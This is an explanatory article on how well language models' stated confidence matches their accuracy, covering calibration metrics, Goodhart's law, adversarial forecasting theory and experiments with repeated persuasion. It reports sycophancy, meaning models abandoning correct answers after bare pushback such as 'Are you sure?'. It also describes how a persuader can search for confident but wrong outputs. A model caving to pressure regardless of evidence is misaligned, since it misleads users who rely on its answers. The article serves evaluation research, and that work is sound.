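# Model calibration on random test sets and under repeated persuasion

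## Calibration, random test sets and repeated persuasion

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of answers matches the share that are correct. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. The same test applies to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in small pieces and assign a probability to each. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition that most later work uses: for every value p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers with confidence p should be correct.

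People who use these systems need some way to decide which answers to check. Two models that are both right 90 per cent of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them marks its errors as doubtful, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. They also looked through the public documentation of nine recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among them, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figure in any. (They allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

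Researchers who measure calibration usually take a fixed list of questions, ask the model each one in a fresh conversation, and compare its confidence with its correctness. These conditions are quite different from a conversation in which a user disputes the answer, repeats a false claim or hunts for mistakes.

### Two formulas and a model that beats one of them

The most common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into M groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

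$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the m-th group, acc its share of correct answers and conf its mean confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

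$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | | ECE = 0.085 |

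The Brier score of the same hundred answers is 0.204. The ten wrong answers given at confidence 0.95 contribute 44 per cent of that score, because squaring gives confident errors far more weight than less confident ones. The ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Putting all hundred into a single group lowers the ECE to 0.065, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.765 and the accuracy of 0.70.

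Suppose a second model is also right 70 times in 100 and reports 0.70 every time. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case. If a model with accuracy a gives every answer the same confidence q, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q². When q equals a, as it does here, the ECE is zero. The second model is therefore perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 30 answers are wrong. For this reason, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading the ECE on its own.

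The Brier score does a little better, ranking the constant model just behind the three-level model. At q = a it reduces to a(1 − a), here 0.210. The AUROC and the Brier skill score make the difference easier to see. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. It is 0.5 for the constant model and 0.65 for the three-level model. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) reports the Brier skill score alongside the plain score. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a model's Brier score to the constant model's, so the constant model scores 0 and the three-level model only about 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate calibration with two models that differ only in whether they mark their errors, but telling those models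 apart takes more than calibration. They make the point about constant confidence themselves, using a model that always predicts 0.7.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported nearly constant confidence. Almost all its confidence scores were between 90 and 100, with a mean near 98, but about 82 per cent of its answers were correct. Subtracting 16 points from every score would bring its ECE close to zero but would not make it easier to tell which answers were wrong.

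The reverse also happens, when a model's estimates are poor as probabilities but fairly good as a ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a related model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. Over the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its mean estimate was 0.617, and it solved nine. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always guessing one half. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved two of the 42 problems it had rated between 0.50 and 0.59, and three of the eight it had rated between 0.80 and 0.89.

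The best current models can do well on both counts when the questions suit them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence figure each time. Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25 per cent would score 0.1875, which is a(1 − a) again. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

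### Where the confidence figure comes from

All these formulas take a confidence figure as given. A language model offers several, and they can disagree about the same answer.

*Sequence likelihood* uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its own answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token w in an answer r has a probability given everything before it. The usual formula takes their geometric mean, so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long:

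$$c = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r}\log p(w \mid \text{preceding tokens})\Bigr)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.71. This score can understate a model's confidence in a fact, because it measures the probability of one wording, and the model may spread its probability over several ways of phrasing the same fact.

*Answer-option probabilities* avoid that difficulty. The question comes with lettered options, and the probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated in this format over a wide range of subjects. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

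*Verbal confidence* is a figure that the model states in its reply, such as "80 per cent". It works with any model, including those whose makers keep the internal probabilities private, and it is the only one of these measures that an ordinary user sees. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a figure given before the model starts reasoning, which can only estimate its chance of answering that question correctly, from one given afterwards, which can take account of the answer it reached.

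In *P(True)*, a method from Kadavath and colleagues, the model proposes an answer, then is given the question and the proposed answer together and labels the answer true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities clustered near one half and were poorly calibrated. Adding a few examples helped considerably.

*Agreement across samples* estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as an example. A model that makes the same mistake every time will get the highest confidence score.

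*A trained probe* is a small additional network that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. It requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers.

How far apart these measures lie is visible in the first-turn results of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, for one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on three sets of factual questions. The figures are ECE in percentage points, before anyone has argued with the model:

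| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 | 7.3 | 24.1 |
| Agreement across samples | 19.8 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| Verbal confidence | 22.0 | 15.1 | 41.7 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 18.2 | 32.8 |
| Trained probe | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The probe has an advantage because Zhang and colleagues trained it on graded answers from the same question sets, with an objective designed to reduce this error. The ranking of the others varies by dataset, with agreement across samples last on SciQ and first on Natural Questions. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded the answers, which adds some noise. Calling a model "calibrated" therefore means little without specifying the measure and the questions.

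### What a random test set can support

A sample is *iid* (independent and identically distributed) when every item comes from the same source by the same procedure and the choice of one item does not influence the choice of another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this assumption explicit for benchmarks by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. If the questions come in clusters, such as several about one text, they are not independent, and correcting for this can make the standard error more than three times as large.

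The definition of calibration contains the same condition. Guo and colleagues define it using a probability over a single joint distribution of questions and correct answers, and their methods for repairing calibration assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the data used for the repair. Calibration is thus a property of a model together with a source of questions. A low ECE on a benchmark supports claims only about further questions chosen from the same source in the same way.

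Kadavath and colleagues found this problem in a setting with no opponent. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model, using only trivia questions, to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. On new trivia questions from the same collection, the predictions were very well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.151. On a story-completion task called LAMBADA, the model gave itself a low probability of being correct on almost every item, and its Brier score was 0.431. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training lowered the LAMBADA score to 0.108. The model could therefore learn to predict its accuracy on LAMBADA, but its good calibration on trivia had not been evidence that it would be well calibrated there.

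The conjecture study departs from random sampling in a different way. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra drew up the list of problems itself and kept those on which it gave itself at least an even chance of success. This selection would tend to favor problems on which the model had overestimated its chances, so its ECE of 0.513 is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts would be on conjectures that a mathematician drew at random.

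Conversation violates both parts of the assumption. As *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues, the model's earlier replies become part of the input to its later ones, so the outputs are not independent. The messages also do not come from a fixed source, because the user reads each reply before deciding what to write next.

### Three meanings of repetition

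Studies of persistence use the word "repeated" for three procedures that have different effects on calibration.

An *independent repeat* is the same question asked in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier attempts and no pressure on the model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times this way and averaged the results. Models generate text partly at random, so the answers vary between runs, and repeating the benchmark shows how much.

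*Repeated turns* take place inside one conversation. The model answers, a persuader objects, and the model answers again with the whole exchange in its context. A persuader is any user, program or other model that tries to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues use this setup and compute the ECE separately for each turn, which they call ECE@T. Their simple persuader draws each message at random from a prepared set, regardless of what the model has said, except that it stops once the answer changes.

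In *repeated attempts with selection*, a persuader tries many messages, questions or conversations and keeps whichever works. The individual attempts may look exactly like independent repeats. Suppose a model answers the same question correctly in 19 of 20 fresh conversations. A researcher who averages over all 20 measures 95 per cent accuracy. A persuader who wants a wrong answer keeps the one conversation that contains it and discards the rest, so anyone who sees only that transcript sees a wrong answer with whatever confidence the model gave it. An adaptive persuader chooses each new message or target based on the model's responses, and so need not rely on chance to get a wrong answer.

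Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises against the measure. A model's confidence may fail in this way if it tracks correctness on random questions but a persuader then searches for cases where the model is confident and wrong.

Calibration is measured here on random questions, each asked once. Experiments are needed to determine whether it fails, and how badly, when a user keeps arguing, repeats a false claim or looks for the model's mistakes, and we first need to work out how to test this.

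## Why a persuader's choices can break calibration

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of the failures that Goodhart's law covers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes each in terms of a goal and a proxy, the quantity people measure because they cannot measure the goal itself. Here the goal is a correct answer and the proxy is the model's confidence in it.

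*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without an opponent. If the proxy is the goal plus noise, anyone who picks the highest value of the proxy is partly selecting for noise. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who drafts a basketball team on height alone and gets good players, but not as good as their height suggests. A user who asks a hundred questions and acts on the most confident answer runs the same risk.

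In the *extremal* variant, strong selection produces cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. A model that is calibrated on short factual questions may remain calibrated on more questions of that kind but lose calibration by the fortieth turn of an argument.

The *causal* variant arises when someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not cause rain. Similarly, a model's confident answers may be right more often on a benchmark, but a user who persuades it to raise its confidence in an answer from 70 to 95 per cent does not change whether the answer is right.

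In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. A persuader who knows that readers trust answers given with over 90 per cent confidence has a reason to look for falsehoods to which the model assigns that much confidence, and can automate the search. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an opponent has no motive to start until testing is over, so the tests may not reveal the problem.

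They expect regressional failures to appear under the weakest optimisation and adversarial ones under the strongest. One message can cause several kinds of failure at once, for instance if it raises confidence because it is unlike anything in the benchmark.

### The best of a hundred scores

Suppose each of 100 candidates has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and a score equal to that value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best score averages about 3.55. Truth and error contribute equally to the spread, which means that on average each accounts for half of any given score:

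$$\mathbb{E}[\text{truth} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The true value of the candidate with the best score therefore averages only about 1.77. The bias comes from picking the best score, since the errors average zero for every candidate. It is usually called the optimiser's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

Halving every score before choosing removes the disappointment. The same candidate wins, but its score and its true value now both average 1.77. The halved score is a Bayes estimate, which allows for noise by pulling each score towards typical values. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such estimates are often too hard to compute and are reliable only if the assumed distributions match the real ones.

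The right correction also depends on how error and truth are related. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze the case where both are normally distributed and may be correlated. If the truth has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b, and their covariance is c, the share of a very high score that comes from the truth approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). For a = 2 and b = 1, that share is 0.67 when truth and error are independent, 0.63 when c is 0.5, and 0.75 when c is −0.5. A persuader who changes the mix of questions can change all three quantities, and a correction fitted to the old mix will then be wrong.

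### What a calibrated score survives

Confidence that meets the definition of calibration already contains this correction. It stays calibrated if someone keeps only the answers above 0.9, or only the highest of all, because a rule that depends on the score alone treats right and wrong answers with the same score alike:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{selected}) = p$$

This protection requires calibration at every value of the score, which a low ECE does not establish. For example, a model might give 10,000 answers, of which 9,980 are perfectly calibrated with confidences up to 0.95. The other 20 have a confidence of 0.99, but only five of them are correct. Those 20 add only about 0.0015 to the ECE, but a user who trusts only the answers at 0.99 will be wrong three times in four.

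The protection also doesn't cover several readings of one claim. If all 100 halved scores are readings of a single true value, as when a persuader puts the same claim to a model in 100 wordings, each score is a proper Bayes estimate on its own. But the highest of them averages 1.25 while the true value averages 0, because choosing a wording doesn't change the claim's true value.

The more serious gap is selection on any other information that predicts error. Take 1,000 claims that a model holds at 95 per cent, with calibration exactly right, so that 950 are true and 50 false. Here is what different people find if they choose which claims to bring up:

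| Who chooses | Claims kept | True | Accuracy | Gap from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone choosing at random | about 100 | about 95 | 95% | 0 |
| Someone whose hunches pick out 20% of the false claims and 10% of the true | 105 | 95 | 90% | 5 points |
| Someone whose hunches pick out 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true | 135 | 95 | 70% | 25 points |
| Someone who knows which claims are false | 50 | 0 | 0% | 95 points |

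The model and the confidence it reports are the same in every row. A persuader does not need to be an expert to cause the harm shown in the third row, which takes only a rough idea of which subjects the model confuses.

A persuader's choices can raise the error rate only up to a limit. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this limit in connection with quantilization, a proposal for optimising mildly by choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is c, the average error over any fraction f of it is at most c/f. When 5 per cent of claims are false, a persuader who must keep at least one claim in ten can raise the error rate to at most 50 per cent, while one who may keep only one in twenty can raise it to 100 per cent. Reducing errors therefore helps mainly against persuaders who must keep a large share of the claims.

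### Calibration within groups

Requiring calibration within groups of claims as well as overall partly solves this problem. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 claims are about chemistry and 495 of those are true, while the other 500 are about local history and 455 of those are true. The total is still 950, so the model's 95 per cent confidence is calibrated overall. But if a persuader sticks to local history, the model will still be 95 per cent confident in claims that are true only 91 per cent of the time.

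Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in 2018 to deal with this. In the notation of *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), a group is a function g that gives each question x and forecast p a weight between 0 and 1, and y is the outcome. The error for one group adds up the weighted misses separately at each forecast value v, and the multicalibration error is the worst result over a chosen collection of groups:

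$$\mathrm{Err}(g) = \sum_{v}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t = v} g(x_t, p_t)\,(p_t - y_t)\Bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{MCerr} = \max_{g}\,\mathrm{Err}(g)$$

A multicalibrated model would report 99 per cent on the chemistry claims and 91 on the history ones, and a persuader who selected by subject would gain nothing. However, multicalibration protects only the groups on a list that someone has to write in advance, and each group needs enough graded answers. With 20 answers at 95 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five points. An informed persuader selects claims that the model has wrong, and nobody can tell from the question and the forecast whether a claim belongs to that group without already having the answer.

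*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no procedure working from a finite dataset can verify a deterministic forecaster's calibration on each individual case, or on groups that an adversary picks. Intuitively, a question that turns up once has only one outcome, which cannot show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was right.

### When the largest errors are very large

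The harm from selection also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure M equal to a goal G plus an independent error ξ, and examines whether M and G are still correlated among the items with the highest M.

When goals and errors are normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The measure remains useful as long as the selected fraction is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about one item in 3,000 for ε = 0.25.

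Power-law errors behave differently. Under a power law, extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution, and an error known to exceed some threshold will on average exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal between 0 and 1 and an error with decay power β. Among items whose measure passes a high bar m, those with true value g have an average measure of

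$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \ge m,\ G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

With β = 3.5 and a bar of 3, the items that clear the bar average 4.33 on the measure if they are worth 1 and 5.00 if they are worth 0. The worthless items needed larger errors to clear the bar, and larger errors overshoot it by more. Measure and goal are therefore negatively correlated among these items, so further selection does harm. As a rule of thumb for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 should not be used to pick fewer than the top 14 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

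They also simulate a recommendation algorithm tuned to a measure that underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the measure has a true value of 986, while the highest true value available is 56,539. They also construct a case where the error depends on the goal. The average goal value among selected items then falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and constant variance.

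The effect on the goal depends on more than the thickness of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and the goal falls towards its minimum faster when the error has the lighter tail.

Applying these theorems to confidence takes some care because a probability cannot exceed 1, so its error cannot follow a power law. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the theorems could apply to them, but we would have to measure whether a given model's errors have heavy tails on that scale. The 20 answers at 0.99 in the earlier example show a bounded version of the same problem, since the average gap is tiny but the worst answers have the highest confidence.

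### Fifty attempts at one question

A persuader who cannot tell which claims are false can simply try many times. Suppose a persuasive message gets a wrong answer out of a model 2 per cent of the time. If each new attempt on a question has that chance independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

But a success rate of 2 per cent over a set of questions is compatible with something quite different. Perhaps the model always fails on 2 per cent of the questions and never on the rest. Then the fiftieth attempt gets nothing that the first did not, and the figure stays at 2 per cent. Other mixtures fall in between:

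| Where the 2% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One question in five fails 10% of the time | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One question in 25 fails half the time | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| One question in 50 always fails | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All four models look identical to anyone who asks each question once. A model that stated 98 per cent confidence every time would also be equally well calibrated in all four cases.

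If attempts on any given question are independent, 64 per cent is the maximum, because when questions differ in how easily they fail, some attempts are wasted on those that never fail. An adaptive persuader may exceed this maximum, since attempt 12 can draw on what the model said in attempts 1 to 11, which may raise its chance of success well above 2 per cent.

The last row looks reassuring only because the persuader in it is stuck with one question. In the same case, a persuader who can move to a new random question after each unsuccessful try has a 64 per cent chance of finding a failure within 50 tries. So an estimate of how well a model withstands repeated attempts needs to state what the persuader was allowed to vary.

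### Forecasting against an opponent

Up to here the persuader has picked from a fixed stock of questions and replies. Statisticians have long studied a harsher game in which an opponent picks the outcomes. In each of T rounds a forecaster announces a probability, the opponent chooses 1 or 0 (rain or no rain), and both then see what the other did. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, measure the total calibration error as

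$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p}\,\bigl|\,m_p - n_p\,p\,\bigr|$$

where n_p counts the rounds with forecast p and m_p counts how many of those had outcome 1. Dividing by T gives the ECE with a separate group for every distinct forecast.

A persuader can control the outcomes by choosing which claim comes next, even though they can't change whether a claim is true. With a supply of true and false claims at each level of confidence, they can produce any sequence of outcomes they like.

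A forecaster that follows a fixed rule always loses this game. Its next forecast is a function of the history, so the opponent can work it out in advance and set the outcome to 1 if the forecast is below one half and to 0 otherwise. For example, if the forecaster announces 0.6, the outcome is 0, and if it then drops to 0.4, the outcome is 1. Every forecast below one half is too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. The errors at any one forecast value all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the ECE is at least 0.5 whatever the rule and however long the game lasts. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) traces the impossibility result to Oakes and to a different proof by Dawid.

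Foster and Vohra found that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising, even against an opponent who tries to break calibration. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and every past forecast, but not the result of the current random draw. In an example from *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), the forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain with probability one third and a 50 per cent chance with probability two thirds.

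Qiao and Valiant show how a toss like this can reduce the error a forecaster has already built up. Suppose it has rained too rarely on days with a forecast of 0.4 and too often on days with a forecast of 0.6, by at least one day each. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts. If it stays dry, a forecast of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the total error, while a forecast of 0.6 removes 0.6. If it rains, a forecast of 0.4 removes 0.6 and a forecast of 0.6 adds 0.4. The expected change in the error is −0.1 whichever weather the opponent chooses.

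*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a general guarantee, using a short proof that Hart devised in 1995. If the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may itself involve chance, they can compute each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error. Chance variation over T days adds at most ½√(N/T), which falls to 1/(2N) once T reaches N³. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends the result to a forecaster who doesn't know the opponent's strategy. In a finite game with randomised strategies, if the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of the opponent, then some single strategy does equally well against all of them.

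An average error of 1/N is therefore possible after N³ rounds, whatever the opponent does. Foster and Vohra released a technical report in 1991, but their paper was not published until 1998. According to Hart, several journals rejected it because they thought the result could not be true.

### How fast the error can shrink

If reaching an average error of 1/N takes T = N³ rounds, the total error grows as T^(2/3). A forecaster can do better when the outcomes are independent. For fair coin tosses, the best forecast is one half every time, and the total error is the distance between the number of heads and T/2, which is of order √T. Qiao and Valiant point out that a forecaster who knows the probabilities can achieve an error of order √T whenever the outcomes are independent with fixed probabilities, even unequal ones, by announcing the average probability in every round.

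For more than two decades nobody could show that an opponent made the problem harder than coin tosses do. One obstacle was that a forecaster can cancel out old errors with forecasts it knows to be wrong. If rain was too rare on the days with a forecast of one half, the forecaster can keep forecasting one half on days when rain is certain until the record balances. Qiao and Valiant's opponent shifts the odds in whichever direction makes this difficult. It also waits until the total error is large, then repeats one outcome for the rest of the game so that at least half of the error remains. This strategy forces a total error of order T^0.528.

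*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised the lower bound to T^0.54389 using an opponent that never looks at the forecasts. Certain kinds of dependence between outcomes are therefore enough to make calibration harder than it is on independent data. The paper also showed for the first time that a forecaster can beat T^(2/3), but did not specify by how much. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) turned that existence proof into a polynomial-time algorithm. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288, which is less than 0.004 below 2/3.

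Multicalibration has a larger unavoidable error than ordinary calibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3): forecasts well above the true probability, forecasts well below it, and forecasts close to it. Existing algorithms match that rate up to logarithmic factors.

The opponent's advantage also depends on how finely the error measure separates forecasts. Consider a forecaster that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 against the threshold rule. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, so each forecast value taken separately is badly wrong, yet forecasts of about one half come true about half the time. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, analyse a *smooth* calibration error that treats neighbouring forecasts almost alike:

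$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{f}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

Here f is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than the forecast does. Ji and Gu prove that an opponent can always force a smooth error of order √T, which matches the error of the best known forecasters.

| Setting | Total error an opponent or chance can force | Total error a forecaster can achieve | Average per round at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
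|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes, known probabilities | √T | √T | 0.001 |
| Opponent, ordinary calibration error | T^0.54389 | T^0.662942288 | between 0.002 and 0.01 |
| Opponent, multicalibration | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3), up to logarithms | 0.01 |
| Opponent, smooth calibration error | √T | √T | 0.001 |

Some of these results have unknown or large constants, so the last column can be used to compare rates of improvement but not to predict a forecaster's error. In every row the average goes to zero, so an opponent slows calibration but doesn't prevent it, as long as the forecaster follows the game's rules.

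### What a chat model lacks

The forecaster in all these theorems sees the outcome after every round and uses it to adjust, but a chat model normally does not find out whether its last answer was right. The persuader says it was wrong, which may be true or false, and the model has no independent record to check this claim against.

Chat models also lack the kind of hidden randomness the proofs need. They usually sample their words at random, but not under a scheme designed to offset earlier calibration errors. Another difference is that Foster and Vohra's opponent must commit to an outcome before seeing the current forecast, whereas a persuader reads the stated confidence before deciding whether to keep arguing, change the subject or save the transcript.

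Feedback seems harder to do without than secrecy. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes deterministic procedures that achieve smooth calibration, a weaker guarantee, even when the forecast leaks in advance. Ji and Gu cite one such procedure whose forecasts over T rounds stay within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence, or about 0.02 per round when T is 10,000. But these procedures still require each outcome to be revealed before the next forecast.

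The company that runs a model could supply some of that feedback by grading logged conversations and adjusting the reported confidence between conversations. The guarantee would then cover the stream of graded answers. Under Hart's bound, an average error of 0.1 takes 1,000 forecasts, and an average error of 0.01 takes a million. For a single conversation of eight turns, the bound allows an average error of 0.5, which a forecaster can guarantee by announcing a probability of one half every time.

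## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Calibration can look worse after an argument for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. Asking a second time may change the answer by itself, and answers vary by chance in any case. A study can separate these effects by putting the same questions through four conditions and measuring confidence in the same way in each:

| Condition | What the model gets after its first answer | What it measures |
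|---|---|---|
| Independent repeat | The same question in a new conversation | Chance variation |
| Neutral follow-up | A request to answer again, with no objection | The effect of a second turn |
| Misleading persuasion | Pressure towards a wrong answer | Loss of right answers |
| Corrective persuasion | Pressure towards the right answer | Correction of wrong answers |

The effect of pressure is the difference between a persuasion condition and the neutral follow-up. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, create the neutral condition by deletion. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user regardless of the evidence.) They replay a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then ask for a new answer. The control omits the pushback and leaves every other character unchanged. If r_i is the share of replays of question i in which the answer flips, the effect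 of the line over N questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_{i,\text{pressure}} - r_{i,\text{control}}\bigr)$$

Models also change their answers without pressure from the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26 per cent of the time on some of the longer arithmetic problems. A plain flip rate would include all of these changes and so overstate the user's effect.

A bare "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon its answer, even though it contains no argument. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), content-free pushback made Llama 3.1 8B abandon its answer on 38.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions that passed the study's screening, compared with 10.7 per cent for Mistral 7B and 0.8 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

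The baseline has to be a neutral follow-up rather than an independent repeat, because a model that sees its earlier answer tends to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then choose again after a message about a fictitious second model's answer. Gemma changed its choice in 32.5 per cent of trials when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1 per cent when they left it visible. Suppose a model changes 20 per cent of its answers between independent repeats, 5 per cent after a neutral follow-up and 18 per cent after an objection. Comparing the objection with the repeats would suggest that it reduced changes by 2 percentage points, when it added 13 points over the neutral follow-up.

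If a test uses only misleading persuasion, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion towards both wrong and right answers. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.0 per cent of the wrong answers that the user proposed and 42.4 per cent of the right ones, while Qwen2.5-3B accepted 43.5 and 77.8 per cent. Qwen3-4B had first answered about half of the questions correctly, so its overall acceptance rate was 21 per cent. If it had first answered 80 per cent correctly, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 9 per cent.

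The two kinds of message also need the same form. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections raised before and after the model answers. At its two mildest levels, only the earlier objection named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

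Keeping the confidence measure fixed includes keeping the answer format fixed. When Gupta and colleagues put the instruction to reply with a single letter in the question instead of the objection, caving rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 in Qwen3-4B. Neither figure is reliable on its own, but the difference between the models is statistically significant. A fair comparison also has to fix which answer the confidence refers to. A model that goes from 80 per cent confidence in A to 80 per cent in B is as confident in its current answer as before, but its confidence in A has fallen to 20 per cent or less. ECE uses confidence in the current answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues mostly track confidence in the first one.

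### Accuracy, confidence and the gap between them

An ECE that rises from 0 to 0.15 can have several causes. In these invented cases, the model gives every answer the same confidence:

| What happened under pressure | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers lost, confidence unchanged | 65% | 80% | +15 | 0.15 |
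| Accuracy unchanged, confidence up | 80% | 95% | +15 | 0.15 |
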